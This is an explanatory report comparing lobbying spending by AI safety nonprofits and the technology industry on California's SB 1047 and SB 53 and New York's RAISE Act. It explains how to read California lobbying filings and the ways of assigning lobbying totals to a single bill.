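# Lobbying spending by AI safety groups and the technology industry in California and New York

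## The bills, the organisations and the question being asked

Since 2024, legislators in California and New York have passed three bills about frontier AI, meaning the most capable and expensive-to-build general-purpose AI models. Nonprofits that worry about severe harm from these models lobbied for the bills. Technology companies, their investors and their trade associations mostly lobbied against them or tried to change them. Lobbying is paid work to influence what legislators and officials decide. Both states require lobbyists and the organisations that pay them to file public reports of the money, so anyone can compare the two sides' spending, up to a point. The money has also become part of the argument. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, complained that it had "drowned out" the debate on his bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering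 its final stretch* (October 2025).

### The three bills

California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first of the bills. It covered models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. That was roughly ten times the computing power used for any model at the time. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", chiefly mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The version before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) that June also required outside audits from 2028 and set penalties for a first violation of up to 10 per cent of what the model had cost to develop. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September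 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false comfort while smaller ones became just as dangerous.

Newsom then commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, and Wiener drew on its report for SB 53. A developer with a model above the same computing threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework", a description of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that SB 53 sets no standard for the content of these disclosures. A developer above the revenue threshold can be fined up to $1 million if it fails to publish, to report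 or to follow its own framework. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after amendments had narrowed it, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed in June 2025. Bores carried it in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required any company that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The company could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

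Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. New York governors can negotiate such changes, known as chapter amendments, in exchange for signing a bill. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new text from the New York State Senate resembles SB 53. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, drops the ban on release and sets fines of $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

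Saying that a group "supported the RAISE Act" therefore means little without a date, because the bill's text changed before it was signed. The day after the legislative session ended in June 2025, Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York City's technology companies, warned that the bill would squander the state's lead in AI. On the day of the signing, it thanked the governor and praised the coordination with California, though its views had not obviously changed.

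### Who took which position

Five groups of organisations matter here, and they differ in where their money comes from and what they want.

AI safety groups are nonprofits that campaign for rules against severe harm from advanced AI. The main ones are Encode, which began as a youth organisation called Encode Justice; the Secure AI Project; and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research nonprofit in San Francisco. Allied advocacy groups backed the same bills but have wider agendas. Economic Security California Action works mostly on economic policy, and TechEquity on how technology affects work and housing. The allied groups' spending should be counted separately, because much of it would have happened without any frontier AI bill.

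Frontier developers, venture firms and trade associations are mostly on the other side. The developers include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The main venture firms are Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which invest in AI startups. The trade associations lobby for their member companies. TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represent technology firms, and the California Chamber of Commerce represents business in general.

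For California, the best evidence of positions is the analysis that committee staff write before each hearing, which ends with a list of the organisations that have written in. The table gives the main entries from the Assembly privacy committee's hearings of 18 June 2024 and 11 September 2025. "Sponsor" has a special sense in California: an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and helps to write and promote it. The legislator is the bill's author. (In New York, the sponsor is the legislator.)

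| Group | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode: sponsors | Encode and Secure AI Project: sponsors. Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project: support |
| Allied advocacy groups | Economic Security California Action: sponsor. Indivisible's California network: support | Economic Security California Action: sponsor. TechEquity Action and Common Sense Media: support |
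| Frontier developers | None on the list | Anthropic: support. No other on the list |
| Venture firms | Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures: support | Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Y Combinator on the list |
| Trade associations | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, CCIA: oppose. BSA: oppose unless amended | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group: oppose. California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, CCIA: oppose unless amended |

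A company with an empty cell may still have taken a position. A committee records the letters it has by the day of the hearing, so a company that writes later, or writes only to the governor, does not appear. OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August 2024, two months after the hearing. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned publicly against that bill, but neither is on the list. A company can also leave public statements to an association it belongs to. The Verge, in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (December 2025), reported that the AI Alliance, which advertised against the RAISE Act, includes Meta and IBM.

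The number of groups on a list is also a poor measure of spending. SB 1047 had 39 registered supporters and 19 outright opponents in June 2024. The supporters included student groups at Harvard and MIT, and the opponents included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose connection to frontier AI is unclear. Counting the entire lobbying budgets of such groups as industry spending on SB 1047 would inflate the total. Encode appears three times on the SB 53 list under different versions of its name, which could mislead anyone counting supporters or searching for their filings.

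The opponents also wanted different things. Chamber of Progress argued that SB 1047 would favour the largest existing developers. A year later, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet objected that SB 53 covered only large developers and left out small firms whose models might be just as dangerous. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and thanked Wiener for the amendments he had made. An association that takes the negotiating position "oppose unless amended" may be spending its money on getting a bill redrafted.

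Positions on the RAISE Act come from letters and public statements. Nine signatories, including Chamber of Progress, CCIA, NetChoice and the Business Software Alliance, opposed it in the joint letter behind the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Some of them, including R Street, are think tanks with no member companies. On 17 June, CCIA (2025) asked Hochul to veto the act. Venture firms campaigned through the American Innovators Network, which Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) described as a coalition of AI startups and venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. The network argued in *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* that the law would hand the AI market to entrenched technology companies. That complaint reflects venture investors' interests, which is a reason to treat venture firms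 separately from the developers they compete with or fund.

Investors also objected to annual third-party audits in an open letter, which Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* carried. The text that the legislature passed did not require these audits. AI safety groups (including Encode), labour groups, some startups and investors, and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an allied advocacy group, published a letter from parents urging Hochul to sign it.

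### Who pays whom

An organisation that pays to lobby the state government is called a lobbyist employer in California and a client in New York. It can employ its own lobbyist or hire a lobbying firm, whose lobbyists usually work for many clients at once. A firm's income is therefore a poor measure of spending on any one cause, and the better measure is what the employer or client paid.

New York state records reviewed by Transformer list the American Innovators Network as a client of several lobbying firms. Under one contract, J Strategies planned to recruit supporters and mobilise the public through petitions, social media and community outreach. This is grassroots lobbying, which means paying to get the public to press officials instead of contacting them oneself, as in direct lobbying.

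When companies lobby through a trade association, they pay dues, the association hires the lobbyists, and the association appears on the report as the employer or client. If Google pays dues to TechNet and TechNet lobbies on SB 53, a reader who looks only under Google's name will miss that lobbying.

A company like Google or Meta lobbies a state legislature on privacy, children's use of social media, taxes, competition and data centres, and its lobbying total covers all of them. Gounardes told Transformer that he had last seen lobbying as intense as that on the RAISE Act two years earlier, when social media companies fought his bill on children's safety. AI safety groups lobby on far fewer subjects, and a group that works on only one bill in a given year spends its whole total on that bill.

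Because of this difference, comparing the company's total with the nonprofit's exaggerates what the company spent on the bill. But counting only its spending on the bill leaves out the value of its other lobbying. A firm that lobbies all year on ten subjects already has lobbyists whom legislators know, and it can use them on an AI bill at little extra expense.

### Four versions of "who spent more"

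The question "who spent more?" can refer to total lobbying, lobbying on AI, lobbying on one bill, or all political spending, and the answers can conflict. For example, a hypothetical company might spend $2 million on lobbying and give $5 million to a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. A hypothetical nonprofit might lobby only on AI and buy $50,000 of advertising. The company could spend more overall while the nonprofit spends more on AI lobbying.

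| Version of the question | Company | Nonprofit | Who spent more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total lobbying | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | Company, 10 to 1 |
| Lobbying on AI | $300,000 | $200,000 | Company, 1.5 to 1 |
| Lobbying on one bill | $60,000 | $120,000 | Nonprofit, 2 to 1 |
| All political spending | $7,000,000 | $250,000 | Company, 28 to 1 |

A campaigner for the nonprofit could say "ten to one" and a campaigner for the company could say "two to one the other way" without either of them lying. Most public disputes over AI lobbying are like this. To check a claim about spending, a reader first needs to know which row it refers to, which organisations are on each side and which months it covers.

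The four versions also suit different purposes. Total lobbying spending measures an organisation's general influence in a capital. Lobbying spending on one bill is the closest measure of effort on that bill, but it is the hardest to find because a filer's total usually has to be divided by a rule of thumb. All political spending includes elections and advertising, where the sums can be far larger. According to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a super PAC network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has targeted Bores. That money bears on AI policy in New York, but a lobbying total excludes it.

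### Where Anthropic belongs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is hard to place in any two-sided count. It is a frontier developer subject to the laws in question and has a company's usual interests, but it was also the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters of SB 53. In its endorsement, Anthropic said that the bill would make standard practice legally binding, and that without it developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. It also criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. Its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025, but the company supported the version that Hochul signed.

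How to read this depends partly on motive, which people dispute. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the firms they are meant to restrain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company wanted to work with the administration and favoured a national standard. Anthropic still supported a role for the states in June 2026, when it asked Washington not to override their AI laws unless federal standards replaced them (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards*).

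Lobbying reports cannot establish Anthropic's motive, but the totals can be calculated without knowing it. Grouping Anthropic with the AI safety groups would add a large company's whole lobbying budget, on every subject, to theirs, while grouping it with the other developers would count money spent in favour of SB 53 as industry money against regulation. From here on, every total lists Anthropic separately from both the AI safety groups and the other frontier developers.

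OpenAI is treated differently, although it also welcomed the RAISE Act at the signing. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calling the match between New York and California "a big step in the right direction". But he was praising a text the governor had already negotiated, whereas Anthropic's letter on SB 53 reached the committee while the bill could still have failed.

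## How to read a California lobbying report

A reader comparing these groups in California has to start with their quarterly lobbying reports. The Secretary of State publishes the reports on Cal-Access, the state's database of lobbying and campaign filings. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) interprets and enforces the Political Reform Act, which requires them. The best guide to the forms is the FPPC's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), which includes examples completed for invented organisations.

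### Who has to register

An employee who lobbies only for their own employer counts as a lobbyist if they spend at least one-third of their paid time in a calendar month on "direct communication". This means testifying before, talking to, writing to or answering questions from state officials and some of their staff. Alliance for Justice (2023), which advises nonprofits, estimates this threshold at about 45 hours a month for a full-time employee. That is a cautious figure, because one-third of a month's work at 40 hours a week is about 58 hours.

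Someone who lobbies for other organisations counts as a lobbyist once they earn $2,000 across all clients in a calendar month for direct communication with officials. In one of the manual's examples, a contractor earns $1,500 from a company and $700 from a trade association. He has to register as a lobbying firm, and both clients have to file reports. A larger business counts as a lobbying firm if it lobbies for pay and has at least one lobbyist. A business with no lobbyist still counts if it earns $5,000 from lobbying in a quarter and any of its staff contact officials for a client.

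A lobbyist employer must file reports no matter how little it pays. An organisation with no lobbyist or lobbying firm must still report any quarter in which it spends $5,000 or more to influence state decisions. The FPPC calls such an organisation a "$5,000 filer". Advertisements urging people to contact their legislators count towards the $5,000. So do staff travel and the pay of any employee who spends at least 10 per cent of their paid time in a month trying to influence state decisions.

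The manual is from November 2019, but its thresholds still apply. The FPPC's *Second Quarter Update 2026* repeats the Act's definition of a lobbyist as someone who receives $2,000 in a month, or whose principal duties as an employee are to communicate with officials. The one-third test comes from a regulation, the FPPC's *Definition of Lobbyist*. The FPPC's *Lobbying Rules* web page, which lists the gift limits for 2025–2026, has the same $5,000 threshold.

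A small AI safety group can therefore testify on a bill and have no filings. A two-day trip to Sacramento by its director takes far less than a third of the month and may cost only a few hundred dollars. Companies benefit from a different exception, under which an employee who speaks to officials as a subject-matter expert, accompanied by the company's registered lobbyist, is not engaged in direct communication. This lets a company send its engineers to brief legislators without registering them. A lobbying firm can also work for a client free of charge without adding that client to its registration, according to the FPPC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

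### The forms and the deadlines

Each kind of filer has its own form, and some forms are attachments to others.

| Form | Who files it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 615 | Each lobbyist | Meals, gifts and other benefits for officials, and campaign contributions. No salary |
| 625 | Lobbying firm | What each client paid, and the bills the firm lobbied on for that client |
| 635 | Lobbyist employer or coalition | The bills lobbied, and all the organisation's reportable lobbying payments |
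| 640 | Attachment to Form 635 or 645 | "Other payments", such as advertising, research and overheads |
| 630 | Attachment, from a coalition's member | Payments to the coalition |
| 635-C | Attachment, from a coalition | Payments from each member |
| 645 | $5,000 filer | The bills lobbied, and payments in that quarter |
| 690 | Anyone correcting a report | The changes |

Form 635 is the one to look for when comparing organisations. Form 645 does the same job for those without a lobbyist.

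Reports are due on 30 April, 31 July, 31 October and 31 January, each covering the calendar quarter that ended the month before. Lobbyist employers must file every quarter, even if they did no lobbying. A $5,000 filer reports only the quarters in which it reaches the threshold, so a gap in its filings may be legal.

The forms also show running totals from the start of the two-year legislative session, which begins in January of each odd-numbered year. Adding these totals together counts the same spending more than once. If an organisation pays its lobbying firm $10,000 in each of the session's eight quarters, it spends $80,000, but the running totals on its eight reports add up to $360,000. The figure for 2026 alone is the running total at the end of 2026 minus the one at the end of 2025.

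### The employer's report, line by line

The manual's example of Form 635 is from the California Care Providers' Association, an invented trade group, for the first quarter of a session.

| Line | Type of payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | In-house lobbyists | $62,021.04 |
| B | Lobbying firms | $9,000.00 |
| C | Activity expenses | $12,616.80 |
| D | Other payments to influence | $32,919.12 |
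| | Grand total (A to D) | $116,556.96 |
| E | Public Utilities Commission testimony | $0 |

Line A covers the gross wages and expenses of the organisation's own lobbyists. It leaves out payroll taxes and the employer's routine contributions to health and retirement plans, so it understates what a lobbyist costs. If a lobbyist also does other work, the employer reports only the lobbying share, which it estimates itself. In a model memo in the manual, an employer decides from the previous year's timesheets to report 75 per cent of its lobbyist's salary for three quarters and 10 per cent for the fourth. The employer keeps that memo in its files, so a reader of Cal-Access sees only the reported amount.

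Line B covers payments to lobbying firms, again only for lobbying the state. In the manual's example, a client pays a firm $15,000 to lobby on a state bill, $10,000 to lobby Congress and $25,000 for a court case. Only the $15,000 is reportable.

Activity expenses, on line C, are payments that benefit officials or their immediate families. Most of the entries in the example are for breakfasts, dinners and a reception, but the largest, $10,225.50, is for salary and expenses the association paid to the spouse of a lawyer at a state agency.

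Line D includes most of what a campaign spends away from the Capitol. It covers lobbying overheads, payments to coalitions, research, advertising and efforts to get the public to contact officials. It also covers a share of the pay of other staff who spend at least 10 per cent of their time in a month on lobbying. The FPPC confirmed in 2026 that once an organisation qualifies as a lobbyist employer, it must report all such payments unless a specific exception applies.

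On Form 640, the organisation must name anyone it paid $2,500 or more in the quarter for these purposes, and add a letter for the main purpose of the payment. "A" means advertising, "R" means research, and "P" means public affairs, which includes grassroots campaigns and social media. The letter covers the whole payment, so if an employer pays an advertising firm $100,000 and $10,000 of that is for advice on strategy, all $100,000 goes under "A". A large advertising campaign against an AI bill would appear on this form, so a reader who looked only at payments to lobbying firms would miss it.

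In the manual's example, Form 635 lists $29,919.12 for other payments excluding coalitions, but the completed Form 640 for the same association and quarter lists $21,500. If a real filing has a mismatch like this, it is worth checking for a later amendment before using either number.

The grand total excludes line E, which is for the Public Utilities Commission, the regulator of services such as electricity. Line E covers testimony in utility rate cases and some related proceedings. However, payments to a lobbyist or lobbying firm for this work go on line A or B, according to the FPPC's 2026 update, so the grand total can include some of it. Campaign contributions are in a separate part of the form and are never in the total. The association's report gives only the name and number of its political committee, whose own filings contain the amounts.

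### Bills without amounts or positions

The report lists all the bills in a single box on the first page. The care providers' association lists AB 12, AB 58, AB 268, SB 243, SB 441 and a state regulation, with one total of $116,556.96 for all six. It might have spent nearly all of that on AB 12, or nearly all of it on the regulation. The form has no column for the amount spent on each bill, so dividing the total requires an assumption.

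The report has no column for the filer's position either. Anthropic supported SB 53 and Chamber of Progress opposed it, but a report from either would just list "SB 53". Readers have to find the position elsewhere, such as in the committee analyses, and it can change within a quarter.

Listing a bill should mean that the organisation lobbied on it. The FPPC's manual tells filers to list only bills that they "actively lobbied" and to leave out those they only monitored. A filer actively lobbied a bill if someone communicated directly with an official about it on the filer's behalf, or if the filer told someone to do so. Filers may describe a bill instead of giving its number, so a search for "SB 53" can miss a filer who wrote "frontier AI legislation". Bill numbers also start again with each session, so the SB 53 in a report from 2024 is not the frontier AI bill.

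The lobbying firm's report can help narrow down which bills a payment covered. The care providers' firm, Capitol Care, lists only AB 12, AB 58 and AB 268 for this client, so the $9,000 on line B was for those three bills. The association must have lobbied on the other three items by other means, probably through its own lobbyists. For a technology company with several lobbying firms, this comparison can show which of them worked on an AI bill.

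### Counting the same money twice

The care providers' association reported paying Capitol Care $9,000, and Capitol Care reported the same $9,000 as income. Capitol Care's report totals $19,000 because another client, Evercare, paid it $10,000. Adding the firm's $19,000 to the association's $116,556.96 gives $135,556.96, which counts the $9,000 twice and includes Evercare's unrelated $10,000.

Adding up only the reports from employers and $5,000 filers (Forms 635 and 645) avoids counting the same fee twice, and the firms' reports can serve as a check. The two should agree on the nature of each payment but may not agree on the quarter, because a firm reports a fee when it receives the money. A payment for work in August may show up in the firm's report for October to December. Adding up the firms' reports alone can also count fees twice, because firms sometimes subcontract to each other. One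 firm then reports the client's whole fee and the other reports its share of the same fee.

Coalitions cause a similar problem. A lobbying coalition is a group of ten or more organisations that pool their money mainly to hire a lobbyist. It files its own Form 635 and names every member, including any that paid nothing that quarter. In the example, the care providers pay $3,000 to a coalition and include it in their line D. When the coalition spends that money on a lobbyist, it also becomes part of the coalition's total, so adding the two totals counts the $3,000 twice unless it is first subtracted from the association's. A group of fewer than ten is not a coalition under the rules, and each member files as a lobbyist employer.

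Trade associations do more for their members than lobby, so they are not coalitions. Private companies do not report their ordinary dues as lobbying, so adding a company's total to its trade association's usually does not count any spending twice. But a payment beyond regular dues to hire a lobbyist does count as the member's own lobbying, so a special levy to fight an AI bill could appear in both reports.

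### One organisation, several names

Organisations often file under a legal name that differs from the one the public knows, and some include more than one legal entity. The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, are separate nonprofits. Encode's filings could be under its current name or its old one. A company may also lobby through a subsidiary.

Searching for a single name can miss some of an organisation's spending, but adding up every report filed under a similar name can count spending twice if one of them is an amended copy of a report already in the total. Each Form 635 has a business address, the names of any in-house lobbyists and the signature of a responsible officer, which together usually show whether two filers are the same organisation.

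Companies sometimes hire lobbying firms through an intermediary. In one of the manual's examples, a company hires a public relations firm, which hires a lobbying firm for it. The company and the lobbying firm must both report the public relations firm's role, but the public relations firm does not register. The company is the lobbyist employer, so the money counts toward its total.

### Reports that come out after the vote

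The most important lobbying on a bill often happens in the last weeks of a session, and the reports for those weeks come out too late to affect the result. When the Assembly privacy committee heard SB 1047 on 18 June 2024, the most recent reports covered spending through March. OpenAI announced its opposition in August and Newsom vetoed the bill in September, but reports for July to September were not due until 31 October.

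The same thing happened a year later. At the SB 53 hearing on 11 September 2025, legislators could have looked up what each side had spent by the end of June. Spending on the final amendments, and on persuading Newsom to sign or veto the bill, was not due for publication until a month after he had signed it. (Lobbying the governor on a bill counts as lobbying on legislation, so it belongs in the same report.)

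SB 459, a 2022 law, would shorten the reporting delay, but the FPPC lists it among provisions that have not yet taken effect. During the 60 days before the legislature is due to adjourn, an organisation that agrees to pay a new lobbying firm $5,000 or more would have to report the agreement and the bills involved within 48 hours. Anyone who spent $5,000 or more in a quarter on advertisements about a bill would have to report the spending and the advertisements' position on the bill within 72 hours.

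The 48-hour rule would apply only to firms the organisation did not already employ. A large company could pay its usual firm much more in August without reporting the increase early, but a startup or AI safety group hiring its first lobbyist that month would have to report within two days. Except for advertising, SB 459 would still not require filers to give a position on each bill.

### Late reports and fines

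Penalties for filing late are small. In 2026 the FPPC fined the talent agency Creative Artists Agency $300, the Transportation Workers Union $320 and Charlotte's Web Inc. $425, each for failing to file one employer report on time. The union's and Charlotte's Web's late reports were from the 2019–2020 session, so those fines came about five years or more after the deadline. Such fines are trivial for an employer that spends even $50,000 a quarter on lobbying, and they come too late to help anyone following a bill.

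The state also audits a random 25 per cent of registered lobbying organisations in each cycle, according to Alliance for Justice. But the FPPC's update for the second quarter of 2026 listed no significant lobbying cases.

Corrections have no deadline, although the FPPC asks filers to make them as soon as practicable. A total copied from Cal-Access in November may therefore be wrong by February. Anyone publishing a comparison should give the date they looked up the figures and, where a report is missing, treat the spending as unknown rather than zero.

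### The replacement for Cal-Access

Cal-Access has had no major redesign since the early 2000s, and California has been trying to replace it for ten years. According to CalMatters' *Why it took 10 years and $92 million for California to make* (2026), a 2016 law required a new system by the end of 2019 and provided $11.6 million to build it. After Shirley Weber became Secretary of State in 2021, her office decided that the existing work was unusable and started again. The projected cost is now $92 million. In May 2026 a project official assured legislators that the system would be running by November. Shortly before that deadline, Weber's office postponed the launch to 16 February 2027, saying the software was unfinished.

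California will move old filings to the new system and close the current site, according to the Secretary of State's *CAL-ACCESS Replacement System (CARS) Go-Live Updates*. Users will search plain-language descriptions of lobbying activity instead of forms. Once the system is running, a 2025 law will remove references to "forms" from the Political Reform Act, according to the FPPC's *Recent Changes to the Political Reform Act* (2026), so the form numbers above may disappear. The four parts of the employer's total should remain, because the Act itself requires employers to report payments to lobbying firms, payments to in-house lobbyists, activity expenses and other payments separately. Anyone comparing several years of reports would be wise to download the old ones before the switch.

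The faster reports under SB 459 also depend on the new system, because the law takes effect one year after the Secretary of State certifies it. Legislators amended part of SB 459 in 2025, as the version of the Act on Counsel Stack shows. If the Secretary of State certifies the system on the new launch date, the rules will start in February 2028 and first cover an end-of-session rush that summer.

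## How to assign a lobbying total to an AI bill

California's reports do not divide a filer's total among its bills, so anyone estimating what a company spent on SB 1047 has to choose a rule for dividing it. The choice of rule can determine which side appears to have spent more.

### Four methods

The upper-bound method counts a filer's whole lobbying total toward every bill it lists. If a company pays $60,000 and lists ten bills, the method counts $60,000 for each. That is the most the company could have spent on any one bill, but the figures can't be added across bills because the same $60,000 would be counted ten times. The method makes companies that list many bills look like bigger spenders and leaves the figure for a nonprofit that lists one bill unchanged, so it suits AI safety groups that want to show how much industry outspent them.

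Journalists often report lobbying totals that include work on other issues. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put the income of Washington lobbying firms from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. The reporters added up the full income on filings that mentioned AI, and cautioned that filers do not have to divide it by issue. They also left out the reports that companies file on their own lobbyists, so federal AI lobbying could exceed $130 million. An OpenSecrets analysis, republished as Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, gives a much larger figure for 2025, $503 million, which covers all lobbying, on any subject, by health, finance, insurance and property organisations active on AI.

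The equal-split method divides a payment evenly among the bills listed, so the company above would count as $6,000 on each. The shares add up to what the filer paid. Researchers on climate lobbying have divided federal totals in a similar way because they lacked figures by issue. But nobody lobbies equally on everything. The company may have fought one bill for months and sent a single letter about each of the other nine. The true figure for a bill could be anything from a few dollars to the whole payment, so an equal share is not a minimum. The method also favors the industry, because longer lists mean smaller shares. It shrinks the amounts assigned to large companies and leaves a single-bill nonprofit at its full total.

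The sole-subject method counts only filers that list nothing except AI, and it counts their full spending. Because no filer's total has to be divided among issues, the dollar figures are the most reliable of any method. The Center for Public Integrity made a similar distinction in a study of climate lobbying, coding each record by whether the client had hired the lobbyist for climate policy alone or for several issues. For AI, the method excludes Google, Meta and most trade associations but keeps the AI safety groups, which then appear to do most of the lobbying. It would also keep a coalition formed to fight AI bills, such as the American Innovators Network in New York.

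The last method counts filers instead of dollars, so one huge budget cannot dominate the result. It shows how widely a bill worried people, but it gives Meta the same weight as a small city. The total also depends on what is counted. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI at least once in 2025, up 168 per cent from 2022. Counting each pairing of a lobbyist with a client gave 6,110, up 265 per cent. Most of these lobbyists also lobby on other subjects.

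Counting filers usually makes industry look larger, because a company and each of its trade associations file separately, while a small nonprofit may stay below the reporting threshold. Letter counts are less predictable. The Assembly privacy committee's June 2024 list for SB 1047 had about twice as many supporters as outright opponents, but Pluribus News reported that a Senate analysis counted more than three times as many opponents as supporters. The two lists may have been compiled on different dates, and they may differ in how they treat groups that opposed the bill unless it was amended.

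### Three payments in the summer of 2024

The lobbying records for California's *SB 892* (2024), a bill on state purchases of automated decision systems, include six payments for July to September 2024 to firms that also listed SB 1047 in their reports.

| Client | Lobbying firm | Payment | Bills listed | Equal share for SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pinnacle Advocacy | $34,500 | 6 | $5,750 |
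| IBM | Kahn, Soares & Conway | $28,000 | 3 | $9,333 |
| California Chamber of Commerce | California Advisors | $15,000 | 5 | $3,000 |
| Total | | $77,500 | | $18,083 |

The upper bound for SB 1047 is $77,500, more than four times the equal split of about $18,100. Amazon paid more than IBM, but the equal split assigns more of IBM's payment to SB 1047 because IBM's firm listed fewer bills. IBM's share is debatable because its firm named SB 1047 twice, once for the legislature and once for the governor's office. Dividing by entry instead of by bill would give SB 1047 half of IBM's payment, or $14,000. All three clients also listed SB 892 and AB 2930, another bill on automated decisions, so the upper bound is $77,500 for each of the three bills. Adding those bounds would count the same payments three times, for a total of $232,500.

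These are three filers, not the industry. The other three payments in the same records came from the education company Pearson ($42,000), the identity-checking company Socure ($15,000) and Thomson Reuters ($8,000). The records under California Legislature's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act* (2024), or SB 976, add five more:

- Chamber of Progress, $45,000
- Amazon, $37,500 to a second firm, Boot Advocacy
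- Dropbox, $36,000
- Meta, $31,250
- the Civil Justice Association of California, $30,000

Together, the eleven payments from ten clients have an upper bound of $322,250 and an equal split of about $57,600.

That is still not a total for SB 1047, because the records for SB 892 and SB 976 omit any client whose firm listed SB 1047 but neither of those bills. An AI safety group that lobbied only on SB 1047 could not appear in them, so the eleven payments cannot show which side spent more. The records also omit the cost of in-house lobbyists. Microsoft and CCIA both listed SB 1047 in their own reports for the quarter, but these records show no payment from either to a lobbying firm.

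The method could reverse a comparison. Suppose, for example, that a nonprofit paid a firm $30,000 that summer to lobby only on SB 1047.

| Method | Three real clients | Invented nonprofit | Who looks bigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | $77,500 | $30,000 | Real clients, 2.6 to 1 |
| Equal split | $18,083 | $30,000 | Nonprofit, 1.7 to 1 |
| Sole subject | $0 | $30,000 | Nonprofit, with no rival |
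| Number of filers | 3 | 1 | Real clients, 3 to 1 |

The real clients have zeros in the sole-subject row because each lobbied on something besides AI that quarter. Amazon and the California Chamber of Commerce listed the social media bill, and IBM mentioned general procurement in its own report. If the test were applied to each payment instead of each client, IBM's $28,000 would count, since all three bills its lobbying firm listed concern AI or automated decisions.

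A claim about who spent more on a bill is safest if it holds under both dollar methods. If the answer changes with the method, as it does here, it is better to publish both figures with the filers' names and the number of bills each listed. The same applies to annual totals.

### Fees and effort

Amazon paid Pinnacle $34,500 in each of the second and third quarters of 2024. The firm listed six bills each time, including SB 1047, so an equal split assigns the bill $5,750 per quarter. But the third quarter included the final votes on SB 1047 and the weeks when Newsom was deciding whether to veto it. The unchanged payment looks like a retainer, a fixed fee for whatever comes up, which doesn't show when the firm was busy. Dropbox and Socure also paid their firms the same amount in both quarters. Thomson Reuters paid its firm $8,000 in both, but the firm's list shrank from 23 bills to 19, so the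 equal share for SB 1047 rose from $348 to $421.

If Amazon did step up its lobbying that summer, the sign of it is the second firm. The $37,500 was Boot Advocacy's first payment from Amazon in that two-year session. With both firms included, the upper bound for Amazon on SB 1047 rose from $34,500 to $72,000 between the two quarters. A reader who followed only Pinnacle would have seen no change. (Boot Advocacy also listed eleven other bills, so SB 1047 may not be the reason Amazon hired it.)

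Fees can also move in the opposite direction from the work. Meta paid the firm Public Policy Advocates $52,083 in the second quarter, when the firm did not list SB 1047, and $31,250 in the third, when it did. Billing dates may explain some of this. Snap's firm reported $137,000 in the second quarter and nothing in the third, although it still listed 13 bills. PayPal's firm reported nothing in the second quarter and $80,000 in the third. Neither firm listed SB 1047 in those quarters, but a similar pattern on an AI bill would look as if the company had suddenly stopped or started lobbying. Adding up several quarters removes most of the timing problem but does not show how a firm divided its hours among bills.

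### Mistakes in the bill lists

Every method depends on the lists of bills in lobbying reports, and some of those lists are wrong. TechEquity Collaborative's report for January to March 2025 repeats its list from July to September 2024, with all 44 entries in the same order and AB 2785 listed twice. The list includes SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed months earlier, so someone probably copied the old list. Using it as filed would count an allied group's 2025 spending toward a dead bill. A related organisation, TechEquity Action, files separately and listed four bills in the summer quarter of 2024. None was SB 1047, so the $24,000 it paid a lobbying firm that quarter does not belong in an SB 1047 total.

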